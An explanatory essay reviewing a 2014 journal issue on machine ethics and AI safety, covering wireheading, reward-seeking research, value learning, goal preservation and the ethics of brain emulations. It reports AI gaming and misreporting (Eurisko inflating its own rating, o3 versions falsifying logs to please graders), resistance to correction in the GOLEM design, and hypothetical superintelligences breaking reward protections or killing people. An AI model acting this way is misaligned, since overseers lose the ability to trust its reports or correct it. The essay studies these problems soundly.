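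In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard answered the worry about bad models by pointing out that they cause much simpler failures than wireheading. He gave the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This is true of gross errors, which testing would probably expose, but it is less reassuring about small errors in how the model represents success, because an agent that searches hard for high utility is likely to find them. Hibbard still kept the approach and restated it in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

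### Yampolskiy's objections

Yampolskiy defined wireheading broadly as any way of getting a reward without doing the work that is supposed to earn it, so people who forge banknotes and students who hack into a school's computer to change their grades are wireheading. He had only two examples from machines, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to discover useful rules and improve its own methods. Lenat sometimes left it running overnight and found that it had shut itself off. It had changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing. Another time, a rule in Eurisko searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among the rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating even though it had contributed nothing.

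A superintelligence might do more harm than Eurisko did. Yampolskiy suggested that it could kill people to stop them from interfering with its reward, or convert the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger score. Designers could remove the motive for expanding memory by capping the reward, as Ring and Orseau did at 1, but a machine that already had the maximum would still have a reason to kill people who might take it away.

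He then reviewed the remedies that he and others had considered, and found a weakness in each:

| Remedy | How it would work | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessible reward function | Designers hide, encrypt or hardwire it, as Lenat eventually did | A superintelligence would probably break in, or persuade somebody to help, and the restriction may make it less capable |
| Resetting | The function returns to its original form after a short time | The agent can make one temporary change after another |
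| Revulsion | Designers give the agent an aversion to changing its function | This has much the same weaknesses as hiding the function |
| Utility indifference | Designers adjust the function so that the agent gains nothing by changing it | The agent can act indirectly or through third parties |
| External controls | Laws, surveillance or other machines restrain the agent | Rules are unlikely to work well on machines, although a network of machines might police its members |
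| Competition | Machines that wirehead lose out to machines that work | A single dominant superintelligence would have no competitors |
| Learned utility function | The agent weighs many possible functions by the evidence, as Dewey proposed | It may learn to value the wrong thing |
| Utility tied to the real world | The function refers to a learned model, as Hibbard proposed | It is not obvious how to do this |
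| Rational restraint | The agent foresees the results of tampering and declines | Perfect foresight is impossible |

Yampolskiy accepted that most researchers, including Dewey, Hibbard, Omohundro and Yudkowsky, believed a rational agent would choose not to tamper with its reward. Yudkowsky had given the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want people to die and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them. Yampolskiy replied that a real Gandhi would not know what the pill did. He argued that a machine that analysed changes to itself with 99% accuracy would get one decision in a hundred wrong, and since it would make trillions of decisions a second, it would go astray as soon as it was turned on.

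The arithmetic proves less than he claimed, because very few of a machine's decisions would concern its own reward function, and the machine could leave the function alone whenever it was in doubt. Mistakes could still happen, but much more slowly. A machine that approved one change a day, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, would have a 97% chance of making at least one mistake within a year. If the chance of error were one in a million, the yearly risk would be about 0.04%. The risk therefore depends on how often the machine changes itself and how well it checks each change. Many mistakes would break something minor without leading to wireheading.

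Yampolskiy's other argument is weaker. He thought that a machine that fully understood its design might conclude that its real purpose was to fulfil goals in general, and then give itself easier ones. But nothing in Hibbard's formulas corresponds to this general purpose. The agent ranks its options with its present utility function, so switching to an easier goal scores badly unless that function happens to reward it. Yampolskiy pointed to people, who take drugs and are less likely to when they are committed to a cause. People don't have fixed utility functions, as he said himself, so their behaviour is poor evidence about agents that do.

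Hibbard therefore had the better argument about an ideal agent. If its utility depends on the world and it can predict the effects of tampering, it will not tamper. Yampolskiy was still right that the problem was unsolved, but mainly because nobody knew how to tie a utility function to the real world, a doubt he mentioned in only one sentence. Hibbard had shown what such an agent would do, but he had mostly specified it without showing how to build it.

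Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, identified a further problem with Dewey's learned utility functions, which might seem to avoid the need for exact specifications. An agent that acts while it is still learning its values may try to influence what it learns. For example, a household robot might know that its owner will ask it either to tidy up or to cook, and that it can score 0.9 by tidying but only 0.5 by cooking. When it asks the owner which to do, it would have a reason to phrase the question so that the owner chooses tidying. Armstrong set out when certain types of agent do this and described an "indifferent" agent that does not, so indifference proved more useful than its place in Yampolskiy's table suggests.

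### Goals taken too literally

An agent that leaves its reward alone can still do something terrible by following its instructions literally, which Bostrom called perverse instantiation. Yampolskiy's example is an order to make all people happy. A machine could satisfy it by drugging everybody, lobotomizing them, or giving them permanent smiles through plastic surgery. It could also kill everybody, since a statement about all people is trivially true when there are none.

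Hibbard's method does not protect against a badly chosen goal. A robot whose model-based utility counts smiling faces would not tape pictures of smiles over its camera, because the number of real smiles would stay the same. It would instead operate on people's faces to make them smile. Choosing the right goal is even more important when the agent pursues it by changing the world instead of its own inputs.

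Yampolskiy discussed an online project that tried to word common wishes so carefully that nothing could go wrong. Its wish for immortality ran to well over a hundred words, defined "year" and "day" by an international standard, and still attracted a long list of corrections. He suggested developing a language free of ambiguity, but doubted that it would be enough, since longer and more formal wishes leave more room for mistakes. His doubt seems justified. "Make all people happy" goes wrong because the speaker left out most of what they wanted, and a more exact language would not supply it. He placed more hope in a machine with enough common sense to know what people mean. Today's language models usually have that much, and none would need to be told that lobotomies are a bad way to make people happy. But a model that understands a request may still not act on it as the speaker intended.

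Hibbard's Oxford paper instead proposed two agents. The first only watches people and builds a model of the world that includes what each of them values, while simpler machines talk to people on its behalf. The second agent acts, and judges a possible future by asking the modelled people what they think of it. It asks them as they were at the beginning, before it could influence them, since otherwise it could raise its score by making people easier to please. This deals with forced smiles, which hardly anyone would approve of in advance. But people's values change, and an agent that kept updating its record of those values might again have a reason to influence people.

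### From wireheading to reward-seeking

Tom Everitt and colleagues later made the problem more precise. In their model, the true value of a situation passes through a "self-delusion function" before it reaches the agent as a reward. If a dirty room is worth 0.3, a reinforcement learner gains 0.7 by altering the function to always return 1. Everitt and colleagues proposed instead an agent that uses rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. Such an agent would learn nothing from a signal that is 1 whatever the state of the room. Their solution combines Dewey's idea of learning values with Hibbard's insistence that those values concern the world.

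All of this work describes agents whose goals are fixed by definition, whereas the goals of today's models depend on their training. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may end up pursuing the score, the task, or neither, so researchers have to find out its goals by experiment rather than assume them, as Ring and Orseau could.

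Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that reward-hacking and reward-seeking are easy to confuse. Reward-hacking means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means working out what will be rewarded and acting accordingly. A well-known game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model that decides against faking a test result only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves well.

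That second case is hard to detect from behaviour alone, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders rewarded one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the first style. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate minus the second's, so rates of 75% and 25% would give a gap of 50 percentage points. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

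They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed comparatively flat. Later versions also became more willing to break a promise or falsify a log when they believed that graders rewarded finishing the task. One late version, asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block of text describing a grader who preferred even numbers and answered 4.

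The measurement seems to capture a real property of the models. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Kimi K2.5, trained in the same way, changed far less, but the researchers who gave it this training also thought it had learned to reward-hack less strongly.

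None of these models took control of its reward signal, so the results do not directly confirm Ring and Orseau's prediction. They do show a model learning to put satisfying the grader above serving the people it works for, the same preference that leads Ring and Orseau's agent to the delusion box. The time horizon may make a large difference. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, meaning its current task. Such a model has little to gain from guarding a reward channel for years, whereas Ring and Orseau's survival argument depends on an agent that plans far ahead.

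Researchers now also study why training would produce reward-seekers at all. One suggestion is that varied training favors them. If a model trains on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is practiced in about 1% of the training, but the habit of working out what the grader will reward can help on every task. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking comes to dominate when training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose lead author is Teun van der Weij, provides a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments like the one about variety, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

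In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the same growth in reward-seeking. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The toy model would predict roughly this result if Olmo's training was less varied than o3's, but the two models differ in so many other ways that a single failed replication can't show that variety was the reason.

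## Could a machine be given good values and keep them?

An agent that never tampers with its reward still needs a goal worth pursuing. Four papers in the JETAI issue differ on how it could get or keep one. Miles Brundage doubted that anyone could write ethics as a program. András Kornai thought that a sufficiently rational machine would work out morality for itself. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov wanted machines to learn values from other agents, and Ben Goertzel designed a system to protect whatever goals it starts with.

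### Why nobody can simply program in a moral theory

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) accepted that machine ethics might make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but argued that it cannot guarantee good behaviour because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent and the complexity of the world.

*How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, in Philosophy Now, illustrates the problem with an everyday case. You have promised your elderly parents to clear their gutters today, but a friend whose car has broken down asks for a lift and reminds you that you owe her a favour. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, each binding unless a weightier one overrides it. Here the duties to keep a promise and to help your parents conflict with the duties to help your friend and to return a favour. Ross could suggest only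 intuition for deciding between them, which a programmer can't build into a machine.

A programmer might give each duty a number instead. Suppose keeping the promise counts for 5, helping your parents for 2, helping your friend for 3 and returning the favour for 2. The duties to do the gutters then outweigh the duties to your friend by 7 to 5. But if your friend is stranded on a dark motorway, helping her might count for 6, and the duties to her outweigh the others by 8 to 7. Ross's theory doesn't supply these numbers, and small changes to them can reverse the decision.

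The machine also needs facts it may not have, such as whether heavy rain is coming or whether anybody else could collect your friend. It could try to work out the consequences of each choice, but, as with Omohundro's formula, there are soon too many possible futures to compute. People also disagree about the theory. A utilitarian would reject Ross's list and compare how much everybody gains or loses, while a follower of Kant might treat the promise as close to binding. A programmer could combine several theories by weighted vote, but choosing the theories and their weights is another ethical decision that people would dispute.

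Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, concluded that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommended ideal preference theories, which base values on what people would want under better conditions, for example if they knew all the facts. This would help when people's preferences rest on ignorance, but it would not remove disagreement, because two well-informed people can still want different things. The machine would also have to predict what people would want in circumstances that have never existed.

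Brundage argues convincingly that machine ethics can't guarantee good behavior, but a guarantee is a high standard. Conscientious people face the same conflicts and ignorance, and others still trust them with important work. A machine that handled ordinary cases well and referred hard ones to a person could be very useful. This would be much less reassuring if the machine acted too fast to consult anyone and was powerful enough for one mistake to be irreversible, which was the case that worried most of the issue's contributors. Brundage also argued that machine ethics would not ensure good results for society even if researchers solved its technical problems. One obvious reason is that developers could still choose not to use it.

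### Kornai's moral theorem

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) looked for a moral principle that a machine would have to accept whatever its goals were. He didn't seek a complete system of ethics, only enough to prevent an existential threat. He hoped the principle could bind machines as firmly as a mathematical proof does. For example, no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however intelligent it is or however often it rewrites itself, because mathematicians have proved that this is impossible.

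Kornai called his approach the method of bounds. Suppose you want to find the best 500 books out of 1,000 by comparing every possible selection. The exact number of selections is awkward to calculate, but a simple inequality puts it above 10²⁹⁸. At a billion selections a second, the search would take more than 10²⁸⁹ seconds, vastly longer than the lifetime of the universe, so you can rule it out without the exact number. He hoped to limit what a machine would do in the same way, without predicting its behaviour in detail.

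He thought that only mathematics was reliable enough for this. Mass extinctions happen naturally about once every 100 million years, and he did not want a machine to add noticeably to that danger. He assumed that the machine would perform up to 10⁵⁶ logic operations a year and that a single error could be fatal, so it could make at most one error in 10⁶⁴ operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to about one part in 10¹², so he concluded that no physical lock could be good enough.

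These figures are doubtful. Kornai based his 10⁵⁶ on the Planck time, a tiny unit from physics, but one operation per Planck time comes to only about 6 × 10⁵⁰ a year, which would relax the limit to one error in about 10⁵⁹. More importantly, the failure rate of a lock is different from the precision of a measurement. Ten independent locks that each fail once in a million attempts would all fail together once in 10⁶⁰. A superintelligence might defeat all ten with the same trick, which is a good reason to distrust locks, but that problem is unrelated to measurement precision.

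The moral principle comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive it from the mere fact that somebody acts. In outline, an agent has to reason as follows:

1. I do something voluntarily, for a purpose.
2. I therefore regard the purpose as good, if only in the sense that I want to achieve it.
3. I can't achieve purposes in general without freedom and well-being.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
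5. I must therefore claim a right to them.
6. I claim this right because I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant it to every other such agent.

Gewirth called the result the principle of generic consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own. He argued that an agent that rejects it contradicts itself.

Omohundro's chess robot is a useful test of the argument. It acts to win games, and it needs electricity and working parts to do so. Up to step 4, the argument amounts to little more than the claim that the robot has Omohundro's drives, an overlap Kornai himself noticed. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would object to step 5. The robot's need for electricity gives it a reason to stop people from unplugging it, but it doesn't follow that unplugging it would be wrong, or that the robot has to think so.

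Gewirth answers that an agent that claimed no right would have to accept that others are permitted to take away what it needs, which conflicts with regarding those things as necessary. But the robot doesn't have to accept this, because it can predict what people will do and resist them without having any opinion about what they are permitted to do. Step 6 is harder to reject. If the robot did claim a right because it needs freedom to act, denying the same right to others who need freedom for the same reason would be arbitrary. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether wanting something for oneself commits an agent to a claim about how others should behave, and it is hard to see why it would.

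Even a robot that accepted all six steps might not act on them, as Bostrom had pointed out about moral beliefs in general. Kornai recognised this problem, remarking that people often live with contradictions and that the pain is "relatively mild". He gave eating cheesecake as an example of people acting against their own judgement.

Kornai also proposed an enforcement mechanism, which he called speculative. If someone could prove that any logic more powerful than the one behind Gewirth's argument must also prove Gewirth's principle, then the machines with the best logic would accept the principle, outcompete the others and restrain them. Attila the Hun might not follow the argument, Kornai wrote, but more powerful intelligences would, and would keep him in check. However, the theorem would concern only what a machine can prove, and the competitive advantage comes from being able to prove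 more. A machine that proved the principle and then ignored it would have the same advantage.

People would also need the machine to recognise them as agents. Kornai feared that a superintelligence might consider humans too limited to count as agents, much as many people once believed that goldfish have a memory of only three seconds and saw no need to respect a fish's freedom. He suggested building recognition of agents so deeply into machines that they would not want to remove it, or proving that any rational agent ought to have it. He also suggested that people should treat each other better, for example by preventing famines, since a higher intelligence would otherwise have little reason to think well of humanity.

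Kornai wanted a computer to check the argument because he estimated that at least one mathematics or physics paper in a million contains an error. He imagined a bet in which a correct theorem earns you $100 and a false one kills you. He thought few people would bet on the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof is spread over 20,000 pages. Most people who knew the proof of the first Sylow theorem would take the bet, since a computer-checked version needs only 350 lines. Gewirth's argument takes 380 pages, or 60 in a skeleton version, and relies on ordinary language, so it falls well short of Kornai's ideal. A computer could confirm that the conclusion follows from stated premises, but the chess robot would still be a counterexample if one of those premises were that every agent claims a right to what it needs.

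Kornai's position on the orthogonality thesis is more conditional than the denial that Müller's 2016 editorial attributes to him. He thought that people's freedom to choose their goals largely supports the thesis, and that Gewirth's argument would override the thesis only if the argument proved free of errors, and only for machines able to understand it. He did not claim to have shown that the argument was free of errors, and reported that the philosopher Kai Nielsen thought its central claim "just has to be wrong".

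### Learning values from others

In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), a preprint of their JETAI paper, Potapov and Rodionov tried to change AIXI so that it would learn values the way a child does. They distinguished "somatic" rewards, such as pain and pleasure, from the "true" rewards that a teacher supplies. An ordinary AIXI agent would try to maximise even the true rewards directly, perhaps by forcing people to give it high rewards. Potapov and Rodionov therefore wanted the agent to treat rewards as clues about which states of the world are good, and then to value those states for their own sake.

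They agreed with Hibbard that values should concern the world, but rejected his plan for an agent that first learns everybody's values safely and only then acts. New people with unknown values keep being born, so the first stage would never end. They preferred to let the agent's values and abilities grow together. They argued that an infant AGI would be safe because it would not yet understand the world well enough to form a dangerous plan.

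AIXI models the world as a single program with no labelled parts, so there is nothing in the model to attach a value to. Potapov and Rodionov split the model into a shared program S, which captures general regularities, and short descriptions q₁, q₂ and so on, each covering one piece of experience. The agent looks for the S that minimizes the total length, l(S) + Σ l(qᵢ).

Suppose an agent has 1,000 photographs of faces, and describing each one from scratch takes 10,000 bits, or 10 million in all. If a general program for drawing faces takes 50,000 bits and reduces each description to 2,000, the total falls to 2.05 million. The short descriptions record things like who is in the picture and whether they are smiling, and the agent can attach values to these. It can then look for patterns among the descriptions and use them to build more abstract levels, where teachers could attach values to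 subtler things than smiles.

Potapov and Rodionov tested parts of the idea in small artificial worlds, but did not build such an agent. In the first experiment, an agent moved through ten levels with five states on each, collecting random somatic rewards between 0 and 1, and then started again. One action at the end was "bad" and brought a social reward of −100. After a teaching period, the experimenters changed all the somatic rewards and, for some agents, stopped the social ones.

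The agents used a standard learning method called SARSA, which estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. One type of agent saved its estimates at the end of the teaching period as Q′, and afterwards added (1 − γ)γₘQ′(s, a) to every reward it received. The discount factor, γ, makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10, and multiplying by 1 − γ converts that total back to 1 per step. γₘ sets how much weight the old lessons get relative to new somatic rewards.

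The table gives the percentage of bad states that Potapov and Rodionov report, followed by the average reward, including the social penalties:

| World | Social rewards continue | Social rewards stop | Social rewards stop, but the agent has saved Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions have fixed results | 2.1%; 0.48 | 30.2%; 0.0 | 2.1%; 0.43 |
| Actions have random results | 9.2%; 0.073 | 78.4%; −1.14 | 8.9%; 0.076 |
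| Random results, more regular layout | 3.1%; 0.16 | 60.0%; −0.85 | 2.1%; 0.17 |

The agents that saved their lessons did about as well as those still receiving them. It is unclear what the percentages measure. One pass through the world takes 11 moves, so a penalty of 100 on 78.4% of passes would lower the average by about 7 per move, but the reported average is only −1.14. The comparison between agents is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. The test was also easy, because the agents only had to keep avoiding an action for which they had already received a penalty. The larger proposal depends on agents applying what they have learned to dangers that no teacher has shown them.

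In the second experiment, the agent received no lessons and had to discover another agent's values. It first needed evidence that another agent existed. A model that includes a second agent takes longer to describe, but may predict events better. For example, if the simpler model takes 1,000 bits plus 2 for every step of history, and the two-agent model takes 3,000 bits plus 1 for every step, the two-agent model becomes shorter after 2,000 steps. Potapov and Rodionov found a crossover of this kind in their simulations, so in principle an agent that prefers short explanations could detect another agent.

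To find out what the other agent wanted, the learner repeated one action in a given state for a while and recorded how often that state recurred. If an action made the state more frequent, the learner concluded that the other agent liked that action. The other agent then earned almost as much reward as it did when the learner received the other agent's rewards directly, and more than when the learner pursued only its own rewards. The result is striking for such a crude method, but it comes from a tiny world in which the other agent was good at getting what it wanted.

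People are often in situations they dislike, so an agent that judged what people value by how often they were in each situation would wrongly conclude that commuters like traffic jams. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out a deeper ambiguity in the word "values", which can mean what people happen to prefer or ethical principles they could reasonably defend. Behaviour is evidence of preferences, but many people prefer things they could not defend. The learning method also requires the agent to experiment on the people around it. Some experiments, such as moving furniture, are harmless, but changing somebody's medicine would be unacceptable.

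Potapov and Rodionov avoided the question of bad teachers by assuming at first that the other agents have perfect values. They listed several other open questions, including what counts as an agent and how to combine the values of different agents. Combining values raises Brundage's problem again, because a machine that had perfectly learned what your parents and your friend want would still have to choose between the gutters and the car. They also wondered whether an empathic machine might find that the universe can be modelled as an agent and adopt the universe's values.

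They concluded that learned values ensure safe actions, although they had admitted earlier that they could offer no theoretical proof of safety. Their reassurance about infant agents holds only while an agent's values improve at least as fast as its abilities, and nothing in the design makes that happen.

### Goertzel's GOLEM

A machine with good values might lose them when it improves itself. Goertzel (2008) described this "goal drift" in a blog post, *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. A system revises its own code and accidentally ends up with different goals. In the JETAI issue, Goertzel (2014) proposed a remedy called *GOLEM*, or Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, a fixed outer structure that can go around many different AI systems. He offered an "informal but careful" argument that a system built this way may be able to keep its initial goals while it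 becomes radically more intelligent.

An earlier post, Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, appears to describe the forerunner of GOLEM and sets out the parts of the design. The title comes from a Chinese friend who told him that a machine like this needs a traditional Chinese parent, who would watch it from outside and nag it about its original goals. In the design, that role belongs to the Goal Evaluator:

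| Part | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal | No, it is outside the system |
| Historical Repository | Stores the system's past states and actions and what it knows about its surroundings | It is a database, not a program |
| Operating Program | Controls what the system does | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a given Operating Program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
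| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have forecast the past | No |
| Metaprogram | Selects the best Searcher, Predictor and Operating Program and divides computing time between the searches | No |

Suppose the system's goal is to keep a town's water clean, and its current Operating Program has an expected score of 0.8. The Searcher finds a much cleverer program. The Predictor estimates that the new program has a 60% chance of leading to a future that scores 1, and a 40% chance of drifting into selling as much water as possible, which scores 0.1. Its expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, so the Metaprogram keeps the old one. The new program might rate a future of high water sales as perfect, but only the Goal Evaluator's scores count.

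The goal also includes preserving the outer structure, so the system has a reason to leave the Goal Evaluator alone, much as Hibbard's agent has a reason not to cover its camera. A reader of the post said that the first thing to prove was that such a system would not wirehead. Goertzel replied that it could wirehead only by changing its outer structure or its "parent", so proving that these stay the same would also prove that it does not wirehead. He thought such a proof was very likely possible, and had partly worked one out before other work distracted him.

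The proof would need two large assumptions, that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and that nobody interferes with the hardware. The second rules out interference by hackers and rival developers, as well as accidental damage by the system itself. The first is more worrying, because the Searcher is in effect searching for mistakes in the Goal Evaluator. If the Goal Evaluator wrongly gives top marks to one bad program in a million, a search through 100 million programs will find about 100 of them. The Metaprogram will then choose any of these over a correctly scored program with a score of 0.8.

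The Predictor is another weak point. The Tester can check its forecasts only against past events, which can't show how a program much more intelligent than any before it would behave. In the example, the Metaprogram rejected the new program only because the Predictor predicted the drift. If the Predictor had put the chance of drift at 10%, the new program would have scored 0.91 and taken over.

Goertzel thought that preserving a precisely defined goal was probably not the hardest part, provided that designers limited how far the system could change itself. He was more concerned about how to update the goal in the right spirit as the world changes. For example, if chemists discovered a new pollutant, a Goal Evaluator with a fixed list of pollutants would ignore it. A second Goal Evaluator could supervise the first, but then something would have to supervise the second. He also considered basing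 the Goal Evaluator on the combined wishes of humanity, but expected that contact with a superhuman AGI would change what people want, and therefore the goals.

His later work allows for more change. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, describes a tension between a system's drive to preserve itself and its drive to grow into something its earlier forms could not have understood. He looks for ways to give a system either stable goals or goals that change at a moderate pace, while preserving certain critical features.

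### How developers instil values today

Developers of today's language models typically write down how they want a model to behave, then train it with examples and graded answers until it mostly behaves that way. In its published description, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to be honest and to follow instructions from developers and users within limits that OpenAI sets, including limits on harm.

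Brundage's difficulties apply to this document too. A user's instructions can conflict with the limits on harm, just as the promise about the gutters conflicted with helping the stranded friend. No formula settles every such case, so the model has to use judgement where the written guidance gives no answer. This is closer to how people handle Ross's duties than to a programmed moral theory, and it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee Kornai wanted. Brundage later worked on policy at OpenAI, but that is not evidence that his paper influenced the Model Spec.

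Developers can also train a model on the reasons for its rules. Kornai would probably have approved of giving a machine reasons, but his machine, however it was trained, would accept morality because rejecting it would be a contradiction. A language model learns its developer's reasons through training, and other training could teach it different ones.

Potapov and Rodionov's proposal is closer to current practice than Kornai's or Goertzel's, because language models learn much about human values from people's writing and from people's ratings of the models' answers. The agent in Potapov and Rodionov's first experiment kept what it had learned after its social rewards stopped. But Højmark and colleagues' results with o3 suggest that a model can instead learn to optimize for the grader, which is the outcome Potapov and Rodionov were trying to avoid.

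GOLEM has a rough counterpart in the people and programs that evaluate each new model before its release, which are also outside the system and compare it with a standard it did not choose. However, Goertzel's Goal Evaluator would score every possible future before the system changed itself, while developers can test a model in only a small sample of situations. OpenAI can also change its standard, the Model Spec, and has done so several times since 2024. This lets people correct a bad goal, whereas a GOLEM working as designed would resist a correction that lowered its expected score. But it also makes the values of future models depend on who may edit the document.

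## What did the 2014 issue say about harm to simulated minds?

Most of the JETAI papers treat machines as things for people to train, confine and correct. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the last paper in the issue, Anders Sandberg asked whether such treatment could harm the machines. He wrote about whole brain emulation, in which software reproduces the workings of a particular brain. Chalmers had thought this the safest route to advanced AI because an emulation would probably share basic human values, but an emulation might also share the human capacity to suffer.

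### Copying a brain into software

To make an emulation, researchers would scan a brain in detail, build a software model of its physiology and run the model on suitable hardware. Sandberg had in mind a model whose parts would affect one another in essentially the same way as those of the original brain, according to the publisher's press release, *Can software suffer?* (2014). The model would need to include a wiring diagram of the neurons, some other kinds of cell, and systems such as hormones, as Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains. Ordinary AI models work without copying a brain in this way.

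Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe a brain's state in terms of ion concentrations and receptor density, among other things. An emulation could leave out such details only if they average out at a larger scale, much as an engineer can predict the flow of water through a pipe without tracking every molecule. Sandberg acknowledged that this might not hold for brains. He also had to assume that a mind depends on how a brain's parts interact, not on what they are made of. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes him describing brain emulation as a programme for testing such assumptions.

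Animal brains would probably be emulated first because they are smaller, simpler and easier to obtain, according to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. Emulated animals might then replace real ones in laboratories. But Sandberg pointed out in a 2013 talk, reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, that developing an accurate emulation would probably require experiments on animals. If developers used 50,000 real mice to perfect an emulated mouse that then spared laboratories 10,000 mice a year, the project would take five years to spare as many mice as it had used. It would reduce suffering only if the emulated mice suffered less than the real ones would have.

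### How should experimenters act?

Sandberg had worked on computer simulations of neural networks. He said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he once switched off his office computer and wondered whether he had killed something. He decided that his network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he stepped on every day, but that a complex enough network might deserve care.

He expected no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. He therefore proposed that, unless they have evidence otherwise, experimenters should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system", as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, and treat it as they would treat the animal. An emulated mouse would get the same protection as a real one, while an emulated worm would get very little because laboratory rules place few restrictions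 on work with invertebrates.

Sandberg told Ars Technica that if an emulation's electrical activity looked nothing like the animal's, the copy would be a poor one, and this might be evidence that it was not conscious. Seizure-like activity would also suggest that the emulation was not conscious, but he found that case more worrying because the emulation would be closer to a real brain.

The argument is that withholding painkillers from software that feels pain is cruel, while giving them to software that feels nothing wastes only a little effort. If a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that emulated mice feel pain, a painful experiment on 1,000 of them has 100 expected victims, which is more than enough to justify a simple change to the program.

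But Sandberg's default ignores this probability, which matters when the precautions have serious downsides. Suppose the same experiment would need only 200 real mice. Weighting by probability favours using the emulations, with 100 expected victims against 200. If each emulated mouse counts as a full mouse, the comparison becomes 1,000 against 200, which favours using the real animals. The rule is therefore more convincing as a minimum standard of care than as a way to choose between emulated and real mice.

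Sandberg also argued that someone who pinches an emulated mouse's tail acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real mouse's. This argument is about the experimenter's character, so it would hold even if the emulation felt nothing. But people shoot simulated soldiers in games without being cruel, apparently because they are sure nobody feels it. The argument is therefore convincing mainly when there is already some doubt about whether the emulation suffers.

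Sandberg's main practical suggestion was a virtual painkiller. The experimenter would leave out the signals that correspond to pain, which he thought could work far better than real drugs. This would not prevent fear or boredom, and it would make the emulation useless for some research, such as testing new painkillers. Sandberg also considered that an emulated brain needs a simulated body and surroundings, and that the animal's quality of life might suffer if the surroundings were too dull.

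*The Interests of Digital Minds*, on Bostrom's website, describes the "three Rs" of animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine methods to limit distress. Giving emulated animals virtual painkillers is a refinement. Reduction is harder to apply when an experimenter can restart one emulated mouse 10,000 times at almost no cost.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wanted to ban research that might create conscious machines. He compared the first such machines to infants whom researchers had engineered to have mental deficits, and who had nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. Sandberg quoted Metzinger in his talk but did not want to stop the research, although he allowed that software might experience something even worse than suffering. Metzinger's objection is strongest against early, faulty emulations, because a faulty mouse emulation might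 suffer in ways that no mouse does, and treating it like a mouse would not help.

### Could a simulation suffer at all?

Simulated pain may not hurt anyone, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Bishop had argued that running a program is not enough for consciousness. Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, suggested that consciousness might depend on the brain's particular hardware, for example on how it converts information between electrical and chemical forms. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* warns that psychological biases lead people to assume that intelligence and consciousness go together. That warning applies much less to emulations than to chatbots, because the reason to think an emulated mouse suffers is its similarity to a brain that does, not its intelligence.

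In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 article, Chalmers (2014) argues that an upload could be conscious. He imagines replacing the parts of a brain one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job. The person would go on behaving normally, so it would be strange if experience vanished with one particular replacement, or faded away while the person insisted that nothing had changed. The argument is persuasive if electronic parts can do the same job, but a follower of Mandelbaum could deny that they can.

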